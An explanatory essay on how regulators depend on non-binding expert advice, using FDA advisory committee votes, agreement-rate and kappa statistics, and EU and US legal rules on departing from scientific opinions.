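# Regulators' reliance on non-binding expert advice

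## What it means to rely on advice that is not binding

Governments, regulators and courts often ask experts for advisory opinions, which they may be required to consider but need not follow. These opinions inform decisions about which drugs reach pharmacies, which pesticides farmers may spray, whether an aircraft design is fit to fly and, more recently, whether a new AI system is safe enough to release. Decision-makers usually follow the advice, but that does not establish how much they depend on the adviser, which is harder to determine.

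Two votes from the summer of 2026 illustrate the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. On 30 July a committee of outside experts advising the agency voted 10 to 3 in favour of RP1, a modified virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. The FDA had already refused RP1 twice and could have refused it again, but a week later it approved the drug under the brand name Tudriqev. On 29 July the same committee had voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for the heart disease that comes with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting illness. The FDA refused deramiocel in November.

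### The chain of advice

An adviser gives an opinion, a decision-maker with legal authority chooses whether to act on it, and the decision affects other people. With Tudriqev, those people were patients whose melanoma had stopped responding to standard immunotherapy. If a regulator wrongly approves a drug, such patients lose time and suffer side effects without benefit, and if it wrongly refuses one, they miss a treatment that works. The patients chose neither the advisory committee nor the official who approved the drug.

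An FDA advisory committee has limited formal power. The FDA says it "makes the final decisions on all matters that come before the committee". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the Commissioner who heads the agency can put any matter before a committee "as a matter of discretion", and for most products can also choose not to consult one.

A standing committee like this one consists of outside specialists with jobs elsewhere, who meet for a day or two at a time. Advice can also come from a specialist agency, which has permanent staff and does the assessment for a body that holds the power to decide, as the European Food Safety Authority does for the European Commission. A court may appoint an expert for a single dispute, often because the judge could not work through the technical evidence alone. The company whose product is under review may also write the assessment itself, sometimes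 as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company usually knows more about the product than anyone else involved, and it has the most money at stake.

### Agreement and reliance

Reliance on non-binding advice is the extent to which a decision would have been different had the advice been different. The easiest thing to count is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the advice for whatever reason. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, put it at 88% for FDA drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agreement rate doesn't measure reliance, because a list of outcomes can't show what the agency would have done after the opposite vote.

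The approval of Tudriqev is about as good a sign of reliance as the public record offers. In *BLA Second Resubmission Clinical Review* (2026), the FDA's own reviewers recommended a "Complete Response", the agency's term for turning an application down. The biotech news site BioSpace reports in *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* that a director at the FDA's biologics centre overruled them, citing the committee's input. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, saw another sign of reliance in the drug's official label. The label gives a tumour response rate of 24.2%, which is between the 33.6% reported by the company and the 15.7% that FDA staff calculated using a more conservative analysis.

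Even here some doubt remains. According to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*, the agency's leadership had changed that spring, and the acting leaders had begun reversing their predecessors' decisions on other gene therapies before the committee met. They may already have been inclined to approve RP1 and welcomed a vote that made approval easier.

The match between the committee's vote and the FDA's decision is much less informative for deramiocel, although a count of matches would treat the two drugs the same. The FDA had already refused the therapy in July 2025, and BioSpace's *Capricor's regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* describes how the then head of the biologics centre reportedly cancelled a planned committee meeting before that refusal. In its briefing document for the 2026 meeting, the FDA (2026) told members that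 the main trial "did not meet its pre-specified primary and secondary efficacy endpoints". After the vote, Capricor asked the agency to consider a different use, preserving arm function (CGTLive, 2026), so the FDA ended up ruling on a question the committee had not voted on. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency also accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" in the trial; the company's chief executive stands by the data. The FDA might well have refused the therapy even if the committee had voted 9 to 3 for it rather than against it.

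A little arithmetic shows how loose the connection can be. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* is a paper about people who take advice from software, but its definition carries over. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the adviser's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. Where the two coincide the level has no definition, because choosing either comes to the same thing. Call this probability r, and let p be the share of cases in which a regulator already leaned the same way as its adviser. If the regulator keeps to its view in those cases, the agreement rate A is

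A = p + (1 − p) × r

Suppose a regulator matches its advisers in 90 decisions out of 100. If it leaned their way in those 90 cases from the start and rejected their advice in the other ten, then r, the share of initial disagreements in which it followed the advice, is zero. If it leaned their way in only 50 cases and followed them in 40 of the other 50, r is 80%. In general, r = (A − p) / (1 − p), where A is the agreement rate and p is the share of cases in which the regulator leaned the advisers' way from the start. A high agreement rate is therefore compatible with anything from no reliance to a great deal. But r can never be larger than A, so a regulator that matches its advisers 30% of the time follows them in at most 30% of disagreements. The formula doesn't account for a regulator that agreed with the advice from the start but might have switched had the advice gone the other way. That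 kind of reliance can't be observed until the two disagree.

To find p, a researcher has to know what the decision-maker thought before receiving the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses experiments on people working with AI, uses two ways of finding this out. Some experimenters record each person's first judgement and see whether it changes; others compare people who received advice with a control group that received none. There can be no control group for the FDA, but its briefing documents come fairly close to recording a first judgement, since reviewers publish their objections before the committee votes. The record is imperfect, and the FDA warns that the reviewers' conclusions do not necessarily represent its final position.

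Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the match they found. Advisers may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may arrange the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Only persuasion counts as reliance. Arrangement is plausible because the agency picks many of the advisers and writes the question. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* reports that shortly before the July meetings the committee had only four standing members, and the FDA had until two days beforehand to name the rest. On deramiocel, the agency asked for a vote on heart disease alone. BioSpace's *FDA advisers vote against approval of Capricor’s DMD therapy* quotes one member, Cynthia Tifft, who was frustrated with the wording and explained a no vote by "the question that was asked". None of this proves that the FDA steers its advisers, and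 the melanoma vote, which went against the staff's evident view, is some evidence that the members make up their own minds.

### Override, deference and a second meaning of reliance

An override is a decision that goes against the advice. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that in 2025 the agency approved UroGen Pharma's Zusduri after a negative vote and turned down Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. A mismatch between vote and decision is not always an override. Daval and colleagues describe a vote on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, in which the advisers wanted the FDA to delay its decision until the results of a trial came in. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the new use. A comparison of votes with outcomes could record this as a negative vote followed by an approval, although the agency had done what its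 advisers asked.

Deference is a kind of reliance in which an official follows advice without forming a separate judgement on the question it answers. An official can also rely on advice without deferring to it. The director who approved Tudriqev had the reviewers' objections, and granted the approval with "full acknowledgment of the remaining uncertainties" and in the expectation that a further trial would confirm the benefit. The director seems to have weighed the vote against those objections, which an official who had seen only the vote could not have done.

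In drug regulation, "reliance" has a second, technical meaning: one country's regulator uses another's assessment instead of repeating the work. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends this so that national regulators with limited expertise can concentrate on work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as overseeing local manufacturers. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) makes much the same case for medical devices. Regulators adopt this kind of reliance openly, as a policy, whereas dependence on an adviser can develop without anyone having decided on it.

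### Following good advice and catching bad advice

It may be reasonable for a decision-maker to follow an adviser who knows more, even if the decision-maker could not tell when the advice was bad.

Suppose an adviser gets 95 cases in 100 right, and the regulator working alone would get 80. The regulator should then follow the adviser every time, because insisting on its own opinion would do harm, but it will also adopt all five of the adviser's mistakes. Now suppose the adviser's accuracy falls to 70, because the good members have retired or the products have changed. A regulator that has stopped forming its own view will keep following the advice. It will do worse than it would have done alone, and its own files will contain no evidence of this.

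The agency could check the advice against outcomes if the outcomes were known in time. BioSpace reports that the first main results of Tudriqev's confirmatory trial are expected in September 2030, so the committee's advice of July 2026 will go more than four years without a proper test. If the agency refuses a drug, the advice on it may never be tested.

People who get no feedback on an adviser's accuracy tend to rely on agreement instead. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes experiments that varied separately how often an adviser was right and how often the adviser agreed with the participant. Without feedback, the trust participants reported followed agreement and not accuracy, although shifts in their confidence reflected both. Agreement still had some influence when participants could see the adviser's record. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*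 (2026) points to earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning. An agency with its own statisticians differs from participants in an experiment, so the parallel is limited. Still, a regulator could easily take a long run of agreement as proof that its adviser is good, when the two may share the same blind spots.

### Two readings of deference

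On one reading, deference is a sensible division of labour. No agency can employ a leading specialist in every disease, and trying to would waste money. Daval and Kesselheim, in a report on the FDA's committees, credit them with supplying scientific insight and credibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, which draws on interviews with 30 current and former members, describes their recommendations as "suggestive rather than prescriptive" and argues for keeping the votes. After the Tudriqev approval, the anaesthesiologist Shahriar Minokadeh wrote in a BioSpace opinion piece that specialists on the panel had corrected erroneous analyses by the agency's reviewers. Committee members have an interest in thinking that their votes matter, and Minokadeh, who has the fatal nerve disease ALS, has a personal stake in how the FDA treats desperate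 patients. Even so, someone who defers to a better-informed adviser will, on average, decide better.

On the opposing reading, an agency that routinely follows its committee has handed a public decision to people who do not have to defend it. The FDA does have to defend its decisions, because senators can question its head, a president can dismiss that person, and a company can take the agency to court. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, held that whether to approve a drug is not the best question to ask a committee. He said that decision "should be made by full-time civil servants", as quoted in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Worst Pills, Best Pills has the same worry but draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that without a recorded vote, the FDA or the company could spin the discussion however it liked, so the vote helps keep the agency answerable.

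Much of the disagreement depends on what the adviser has been asked. Oncologists and statisticians can judge whether RP1 shrinks tumours that nobody injected, and an official loses little by deferring to them on that. But expertise in melanoma does not settle how much doubt to tolerate when patients have few options left. According to Rao, the committee accepted that the FDA had found real problems in the data, and voted yes largely because of the unmet need, the testimony of patients and carers, and the confirmatory trial already under way. Defenders of the committees can reply that doctors make such judgements with patients every week, that patient representatives sit and vote on the panel, and that an accountable official signs the approval. That signature is a safeguard only if the official is in a position to refuse, as the director was in August 2026 because the agency's own staff had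 put the case for refusal in writing.

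## How often the US drug regulator follows its expert committees

The votes on Tudriqev and deramiocel are two of several hundred. The FDA publishes the minutes of its committee meetings and announces the drugs it approves, so researchers can count how often its decisions match the committees' votes. Their estimates of the agreement rate range from 72% to 88%, depending on the years and method. They also disagree about whether the agency is stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

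### From referral to vote

The director of the FDA division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to consult a committee. In draft guidance, the FDA (2008) told staff to look for strong public interest, controversy, or a need for special expertise, and generally not to consult a committee if they found none of these. Its examples included a drug that is the first of its kind, a drug whose risks and benefits seem about equal, and a drug on which the agency's own scientists disagree.

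A committee usually has nine standing members, serving terms of one to four years. The FDA can add temporary members for a meeting, such as a patient representative or a specialist in the disease. About a dozen medical experts typically take part, along with a non-voting industry representative, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. The agency announces the meeting at least 15 days ahead and sends members background papers. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers each present their case, members of the public can speak, and the committee spends about three hours on questions, discussion and voting.

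The agency also writes the question. Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) gives two typical versions: "Should this drug be approved?" and "Does the benefit outweigh the risk of this drug?" Under the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the question should not be leading, and members should settle what it means before voting. They should vote simultaneously, because early votes in a roll call may sway later ones. McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes* raises the same concern about "herding" in open roll calls. Each member's name and vote are read into the public record, and members may then explain their votes.

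Committee members' comments in discussion can be a poor predictor of their votes. Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie (2019), in *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees*, describe members who spend hours criticizing a company's trials and then turn out to be the drug's strongest supporters. Researchers who compare the committees' advice with the FDA's decisions therefore rely on the votes.

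### Votes and decisions from 2010 to 2021

The 88% figure comes from the largest count for drugs, for which Daval and colleagues collected the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. At just over half of the meetings (219), the committee voted on whether to approve a new drug. Another 59 meetings had a vote on a new use for an existing drug, 28 on a safety measure such as a stronger warning, and eight on whether to withdraw an accelerated approval, which the FDA grants early on preliminary evidence. Most of the remaining meetings had no vote on a regulatory decision.

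There were 314 votes of those four kinds. Daval and colleagues left out five ties, three cases they could not classify and eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced. In 262 of the other 298, the FDA's action matched the committee's majority. The rate was much the same for new drugs (182 of 207), new uses (51 of 57) and safety measures (23 of 26). It was lower for withdrawals (six of eight), but eight votes are too few to conclude much from. The rate was lowest in 2014, when 19 of 26 decisions matched.

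For new drugs, Daval and colleagues checked the outcome twice: one year after each vote, and again on 30 November 2022.

| Committee's majority | FDA had approved the drug | FDA had not approved it | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval, one year after the vote | 127 | 22 | 85% |
| Against approval, one year after the vote | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| For approval, by November 2022 | 142 | 5 | 97% |
| Against approval, by November 2022 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

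After one year, the FDA appeared about equally likely to follow a positive committee vote as a negative one. By the later date, it had approved nearly every drug that committees had supported and a third of those they had opposed. For approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

### Why one study finds the FDA stricter and another more lenient

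Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found a lower agreement rate and what looks like the opposite pattern. Across 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015, including meetings on medical devices, the FDA went against 22% of the recommendations. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its advisers. Zhang told BioWorld (2019) that people often quoted an agreement rate of "more than 90%". An older count of new drug approvals from 1997 to 2006, cited by Daval and colleagues, found disagreement in 28% of cases.

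The number of favourable votes partly explains the three-quarters figure. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA departed from 23% of favourable recommendations and 19% of unfavourable ones. These rates are close, but committees voted in favour far more often than against, so the agency had many more chances to be stricter than its committees.

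The larger reason the two studies differ is the length of follow-up. Zhang and colleagues gave the FDA one year to act. In the data of Daval and colleagues, there were 30 mismatches on new drugs after one year. In 22 of them (73%), the FDA had held back a drug its advisers supported, which is almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022 there were 25 mismatches, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug its advisers opposed. The FDA's apparent leniency therefore comes from what happened after the first year.

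An FDA refusal is rarely final, because the company can run another trial and apply again, as the maker of Tudriqev did twice, but the FDA seldom withdraws an approval. The longer researchers wait, the more refused drugs will have been approved. This raises the agreement rate for positive votes and lowers it for negative votes, whatever the FDA thinks of its advisers. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that, in the earlier study, the FDA was stricter than its committees in 62 decisions. Of these, 48 were on new products, 29 of which later won approval. Counting these 29 as matches would cut the mismatch from 22% to about 14%, but any product approved late after a negative vote would raise it again.

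Brennan's breakdown also suggests that the FDA was slow more than it was strict. In 73 of the 83 mismatches, the committee had endorsed an action that the FDA had not taken a year later. On approvals, the FDA's departures were mostly failures to approve, which count as strict. Committees voted on safety measures at 27 meetings, and the FDA departed from the advice in 13 cases. In 12 of them it had not imposed a measure the committee wanted, which counts as lenient. Zhang and colleagues point out that the FDA, unlike a committee, can ask the company for more data and wait for the answer. Zhang also suggested to BioWorld that the agency may hold back on safety measures to protect its credibility.

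The two studies still appear to differ widely on safety votes, with 13 mismatches in 27 votes in one and three in 26 in the other. Daval and colleagues allowed more time for warnings to reach labels and left out devices, which could explain some of the difference. Because the samples are small, a few cases could account for much of the rest.

Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, read the later figures as a sign of bias towards approval. In a commentary quoted in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023), she proposed that the FDA is really asking its committees, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" She may be right about some drugs, but the asymmetry does not appear at one year. Given enough time, it would appear even at an unbiased agency if companies kept returning with better evidence.

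The FDA could have removed the doubt by asking the committees again, but it usually didn't. Only eight of the 325 meetings with a regulatory vote revisited a question that a committee had already voted on. In six of those eight, the committee changed its vote from no to yes, and the FDA approved all eight drugs after the second meeting. For most of the others, nobody knows how the advisers would have judged the later data, though they would probably have supported some of the late approvals.

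Other approvals plainly went against the committee's advice. In 2019 a committee voted 8 to 5 to delay a decision on selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it that July. According to MedCity News, the agency relied on the existing trial and on confidential early data from the larger one. Olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, had a similar history. The table groups these overrides with drugs whose makers returned years later with a new trial.

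### Correcting for chance

The FDA and its committees would often agree by chance because both favor most drugs. Of the 207 new drugs in the later half of the table, committees supported 147 (71%) and the FDA approved 162 (78%). If the FDA had chosen its 162 approvals at random, it would have approved a drug with a positive vote in about 56% of all cases (0.71 × 0.78) and refused a drug with a negative vote in about 6% (0.29 × 0.22), matching the committees about 62% of the time.

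Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, takes this into account. It divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. With A for the observed agreement rate and E for the rate expected by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E) = (0.88 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 0 means that agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. An agency that approved every drug would have matched the committees in 71% of these cases and scored 0. The FDA scored 0.68, so its 88% agreement with the committees cannot be explained by a shared tendency to approve drugs alone. The one-year figures give a kappa of 0.69, from 86% observed and 55% expected agreement. Kappa barely changes although the direction of the mismatches reverses, because it does not depend on which side was more lenient.

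Neither the raw agreement rate nor kappa can show whether a committee persuaded the agency or the two simply read the evidence the same way. An agency that was already inclined to agree with its committee in 80 of 100 cases, and deferred to it in eight of the other 20, would have an agreement rate of 88%, the same as the FDA's, but the advice would have changed only eight decisions. A second agency that was inclined to agree in just 50 cases and deferred in 38 of the other 50 would have the same agreement rate. If it approved and refused the same drugs as the first, it would also have the same kappa. The published tallies don't show which of the two the FDA resembles.

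### The drugs that never reach a committee

All these figures cover only the drugs that the FDA chose to send for advice, and it has been sending fewer. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reports that the agency took 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee. The share was 59% in 2011 and 6% in 2021. These figures come from a count by Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim, which Craven (2022) summarises in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*. Committees reviewed 114 of the 482 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Meetings of the human drug committees on all subjects also fell, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Across the whole agency, meetings fell from 38 in 2024 to 11 by early November 2025, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills.

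The law allows the FDA to approve a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee, as long as it summarises its reasons in the letter that announces its decision. Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim found these reasons broad and questioned whether the agency has stable criteria for referring drugs to committees. The 2008 guidance was a draft, and they wanted the FDA to publish its criteria so that the public could check individual choices against them.

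The cases the FDA sends to its committees may differ from those it doesn't, and this selection effect could raise or lower the agreement rate. Suppose an agency has to decide on 50 drugs, 40 of them easy and ten hard, and that it and its committee would agree on 39 of the easy ones and six of the hard ones. With those opinions unchanged, the agreement rate is 90% if the agency sends all 50 cases and 60% if it sends only the ten hard ones, as the FDA's guidance suggests it would. The rate is 98% if the agency sends everything except the four hard cases on which it expects the committee to disagree.

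There is little evidence on which of these the FDA has been doing. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, suspect that the agency may use committees selectively to protect its reputation, in which case some of the observed agreement would be an artefact of that selection. Daval and colleagues mention more ordinary possibilities. Meetings take a lot of time and money, the FDA may be relying more on its own reviewers or on industry experts, and the pandemic disrupted its work, although committees could easily meet online. They also found that the agreement rate was fairly steady from year to year. If the FDA had begun referring only the hardest cases, agreement would probably have fallen along with the number of meetings. But committees voted on only eight new drugs in 2021, so a real change could easily go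 unnoticed.

The drugs behind the fall from 55% to 6% were also selected by outcome, since all of them were approved. Any drug that got a negative committee vote and never reached the market is left out. Committees voted for 104 of the 114 approved drugs they had reviewed and against ten, including the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. That 91% share of positive votes makes committees look agreeable. In the wider set that Daval and colleagues assembled, which includes refused drugs and new versions of old ones, 68% of votes on initial approval were in favour.

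Whatever its cause, the decline in referrals matters more for reliance than any change in the agreement rate could. In the first imaginary agency, advice changes eight of every 100 decisions sent to a committee. If the agency sends 55% of its drugs, advice changes between four and five of every 100 decisions overall. If it sends 6%, advice changes about one in 200. An agency can therefore follow its committees as often as before but depend on them very little, because it rarely consults them.

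### What a single yes or no leaves out

To calculate an agreement rate, a researcher has to reduce a day's discussion to one vote, and the choice of vote can change the result. In 1998 the FDA asked a committee about using the antibiotic Synercid for four kinds of infection. For infections with enterococcus bacteria resistant to vancomycin, a powerful older antibiotic, the members voted 7 to 3 that the company had not shown the drug to be safe and effective, then 9 to 1 to recommend approving it for that use. Gulfo and colleagues use the case to argue that a vote on the science differs from a vote on approval. An FDA approval for that use would count as overriding the committee under the first vote but as following it under the second.

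The FDA has usually not asked its committees to vote directly on approval. Gulfo and colleagues cite McKinsey's finding that the agency sought a recommendation on approval at only 85 of 281 meetings on single products from 2001 to 2010. In 2010 the agency's device centre stopped asking for such recommendations, and its panels now vote on safety, on effectiveness and on whether benefits outweigh risks. The centre wanted advisers to stay within their scientific expertise and leave regulatory issues to the agency. Gulfo and colleagues object that the law calls for a recommendation on approval. The centre's reasoning seems sound if the aim is to keep value judgements with accountable officials, but it makes an override harder to see, because the agency can refuse a device after favourable votes on safety and effectiveness and still say that nobody advised it to approve.

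To compare committee votes with FDA decisions, Daval and colleagues used the question on overall approval where there was one, and otherwise counted a committee as favourable if it voted yes on any proposed use. They could not check systematically whether the FDA then approved the drug for the use the advisers had supported. If a committee backed a drug only for severe disease and the FDA approved it for all patients, the study would have counted that as a match. Zhang told Brennan that choosing one question per meeting was also a key limitation of the earlier study, because it misses the misgivings of some members who vote yes.

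Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a committee when the vote was close. They detected no link between these disagreements and members' conflicts of interest, speakers at the public hearing or media coverage. In 2019 a committee split 8 to 8 on sotagliflozin, a diabetes drug, and the FDA rejected it. The FDA approved four of the five products with tied votes that Daval and colleagues excluded from their analysis.

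The FDA's more frequent disagreement with its committees after close votes could reflect the strength of the evidence at least as easily as reliance on their advice. Committee members and FDA reviewers agree when a trial gives a clear answer, but opinions differ both inside and outside the committee when the evidence is unclear. Reliance could produce the same pattern if the FDA finds a united committee harder to defy.

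Membership also matters because the FDA chooses extra members for each meeting. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, recorded how each member voted at 88 drug meetings. Half of the 1,315 participants were temporary. The FDA's action within a year matched the committee's recommendation in 85% of cases. When Chaudhry and colleagues counted the temporary and permanent members as separate committees, the temporary members' majority matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' majority 80.7%, a difference that could well be due to chance. In 18 meetings only one group's majority matched the FDA's action, the temporary members' in 12 and the permanent members' in six.

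This gap could arise because the FDA picks temporary members who share its views, or because those members, often invited for their knowledge of the disease in question, are better at judging the drug. In nine of the 11 cases where the temporary members' majority did not match the FDA, the majority had favoured putting or keeping a drug on the market and the agency had not. The same was true in ten of 17 cases for the permanent members. This pattern fits badly with the first explanation, because members chosen for sharing the agency's views would hardly be expected to differ from it mainly by favouring approvals it did not want to give.

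### How researchers could isolate reliance

Very few studies have tried to measure how committee votes affect the FDA's decisions. Forrest and colleagues searched for every empirical study since 1990 of influences on FDA approvals other than trial data, and found 15. Several counted how often the FDA's decisions matched the votes. Only one, by the political scientists Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer in 2011, tried to estimate the effect of the vote itself. They modelled the FDA's choice to consult a committee, its decision, and the time it took, using data from 1997 to 2006. The larger the share of members voting yes, the more likely the FDA was to approve and the sooner it did so, after allowing for other factors such as the drug's novelty and public attention to the disease.

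This is better than a tally because it partly accounts for which drugs go to committees. The main difficulty remains that a convincing trial wins committee votes and also convinces the FDA's staff, so a model without a good measure of the trial's strength will attribute the trial's effect on the FDA's decision to the committee. Forrest and colleagues warn that few of the 15 studies took the clinical evidence into account, and they call for designs that mimic randomisation.

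The most direct approach would start from the FDA's briefing documents, which record much of what its reviewers thought before the vote. Readers who did not know the outcome could grade each document as leaning towards approval, leaning towards refusal or undecided. Researchers could then count how often the FDA's decision followed the vote when the committee voted against the lean. The staff's final reviews would be a fuller source, and MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA must publish them within 30 days of approving a novel drug. But because that duty applies only after an approval, a researcher who relied on these reviews would find drugs approved because a committee supported them despite sceptical staff, and miss drugs refused because a committee opposed them against the staff's wishes. Reviewers may also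 finish writing after the meeting, when the vote may already have changed their minds.

Close votes offer another way to test whether committees influence the FDA. A drug that wins 7 to 6 probably has much the same evidence behind it as one that loses 6 to 7, so if the FDA approved far more of the narrow winners, the majority vote itself would seem to influence the agency. Researchers would need many narrow votes, and Daval and colleagues had only 207 votes on new drugs, counting every margin. This comparison would also miss any influence that comes through the discussion. An official who reads the transcript of an evenly divided committee may treat both results as the same advice, and could still rely on it heavily.

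The cleanest test of whether committees change the FDA's decisions would need the agency's cooperation. The FDA can't take every new drug to a committee, so it could remove the selection effect by choosing at random among those that qualify equally well, then comparing its decisions on drugs that did and didn't go to a committee. The law seems to allow this, since the FDA may skip a committee if it explains why. But the agency would presumably insist on sending the most disputed drugs, which are the ones on which advice is most likely to change a decision. With a few dozen eligible drugs a year, the comparison would also take many years to detect an effect of eight changed decisions in 100.

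## How law gives non-binding opinions weight

An FDA official who disagrees with an advisory committee faces few legal obstacles. Decision-makers elsewhere are often just as free to reject an opinion, but legal rules make rejecting it harder or make following it the default. Legislators have required decision-makers to explain why they depart from an opinion, specified what happens when politicians cannot agree, and written outside opinions into other rules. Courts sometimes examine the opinion itself, so a decision-maker who followed bad advice can lose the case.

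### Giving reasons for a departure

A company that wants to sell a new biotechnology drug across the European Union applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency's committee on human medicines has 210 days to give an opinion, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the legal decision. Under Article 10 of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), in the version in force in January 2020, the Commission has 15 days to draft that decision. If the draft differs from the opinion, the Commission must attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences".

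An official who agrees with the EMA can attach the agency's documents to the draft decision, but one who disagrees has the same 15 days to write a scientific case against specialists who have had months to study the file.

The draft then goes to national governments, which normally have 22 days to comment and can ask for a discussion in a standing committee of their representatives. If a government raises an important new scientific question that the EMA has not addressed, the application goes back to the agency. If the Commission has doubts, it can therefore ask for another opinion instead of overriding the one it has. It did this in May 2024 with Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after the EMA's committee had advised against renewing the drug's authorisation. The committee reached the same conclusion, and the Commission followed it in March 2025.

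Article 10 does not specify how good the explanation has to be. The EU's Court of First Instance, today's General Court, set a standard in 2002 in a case about animal feed. Farmers were using virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer produced, to make livestock grow faster. Denmark banned it, fearing that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which replied in July 1998 that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark submitted the results of an experiment on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new. In December the EU's governments, meeting as the Council, banned the antibiotic anyway.

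Pfizer sued and lost. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the court treated the committee as purely advisory but required institutions that reject its opinion to give specific reasons. Those reasons must be at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion. The Council met this requirement partly by relying on much of the committee's own analysis of resistance. It disagreed with the committee about whether to wait for firmer proof before acting. The court left that question to politicians because the experts had "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities".

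The court was even more lenient in a companion case brought by Alpharma, which made another feed antibiotic, bacitracin zinc. The Commission had not consulted the committee about the risk from that product, but the court upheld the ban because the institutions could draw on the committee's opinions about similar antibiotics and on reliable reports from international and national bodies. The court said the institutions could skip the official committee only in exceptional circumstances, yet it found such circumstances in both cases.

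US law imposes a similar duty for air pollution. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from a seven-member scientific committee. Under section 307(d)(3), if an EPA proposal differs "in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations, the agency must explain why.

The EPA has departed from the advice anyway, with mixed results in court. In 2006 it kept the annual limit on fine particle pollution at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its advisers had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2009 that the agency had not adequately explained its decision and sent the limit back for reconsideration. The EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012. In 2008 the EPA set the limit for ozone at 0.075 parts per million, above the 0.060 to 0.070 that its advisers had recommended.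 The same court upheld that limit as a health standard in 2013. The committee had not made clear whether its range was based on the science or on a view about how cautious to be, and the court deferred to the EPA on how cautious to be.

European and American judges thus require much the same of a decision-maker who departs from expert advice. One who disputes the adviser's science needs science of similar quality, but one who accepts the science and tolerates a different amount of risk needs much less support. An adviser can make a recommendation harder to override by stating which parts of it are findings.

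### When governments cannot agree

An EU law on genetically modified (GM) food also requires the Commission to explain departures from scientific advice, but the voting rules probably matter more. A company that wants to sell a GM maize needs an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose panels of independent experts assess the maize's safety. The Commission then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of national representatives. They can adopt or block the draft only by a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of countries and their populations. If neither side reaches that majority, an appeal committee votes under the same rule. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission can adopt its own draft.

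National governments have almost never reached the threshold in either direction. *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal* (Paskalev, 2015) describes a twelve-year stalemate in which the Commission routinely authorised GM products for food and feed without the committees' support, sometimes against a clear majority of countries. Paskalev found "not a single example" in this field of the Commission departing from EFSA's opinion.

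The approval of the Amflora potato shows how slow the process can be. The chemical company BASF had engineered the potato to produce industrial starch, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion. National representatives voted in 2006 and ministers in 2007, but neither vote produced a majority for or against. The Commission could then have authorised the potato, but it first asked EFSA to re-examine an antibiotic resistance gene in the plant. EFSA confirmed its view in 2009, with some experts dissenting, and the Commission authorised cultivation in March 2010.

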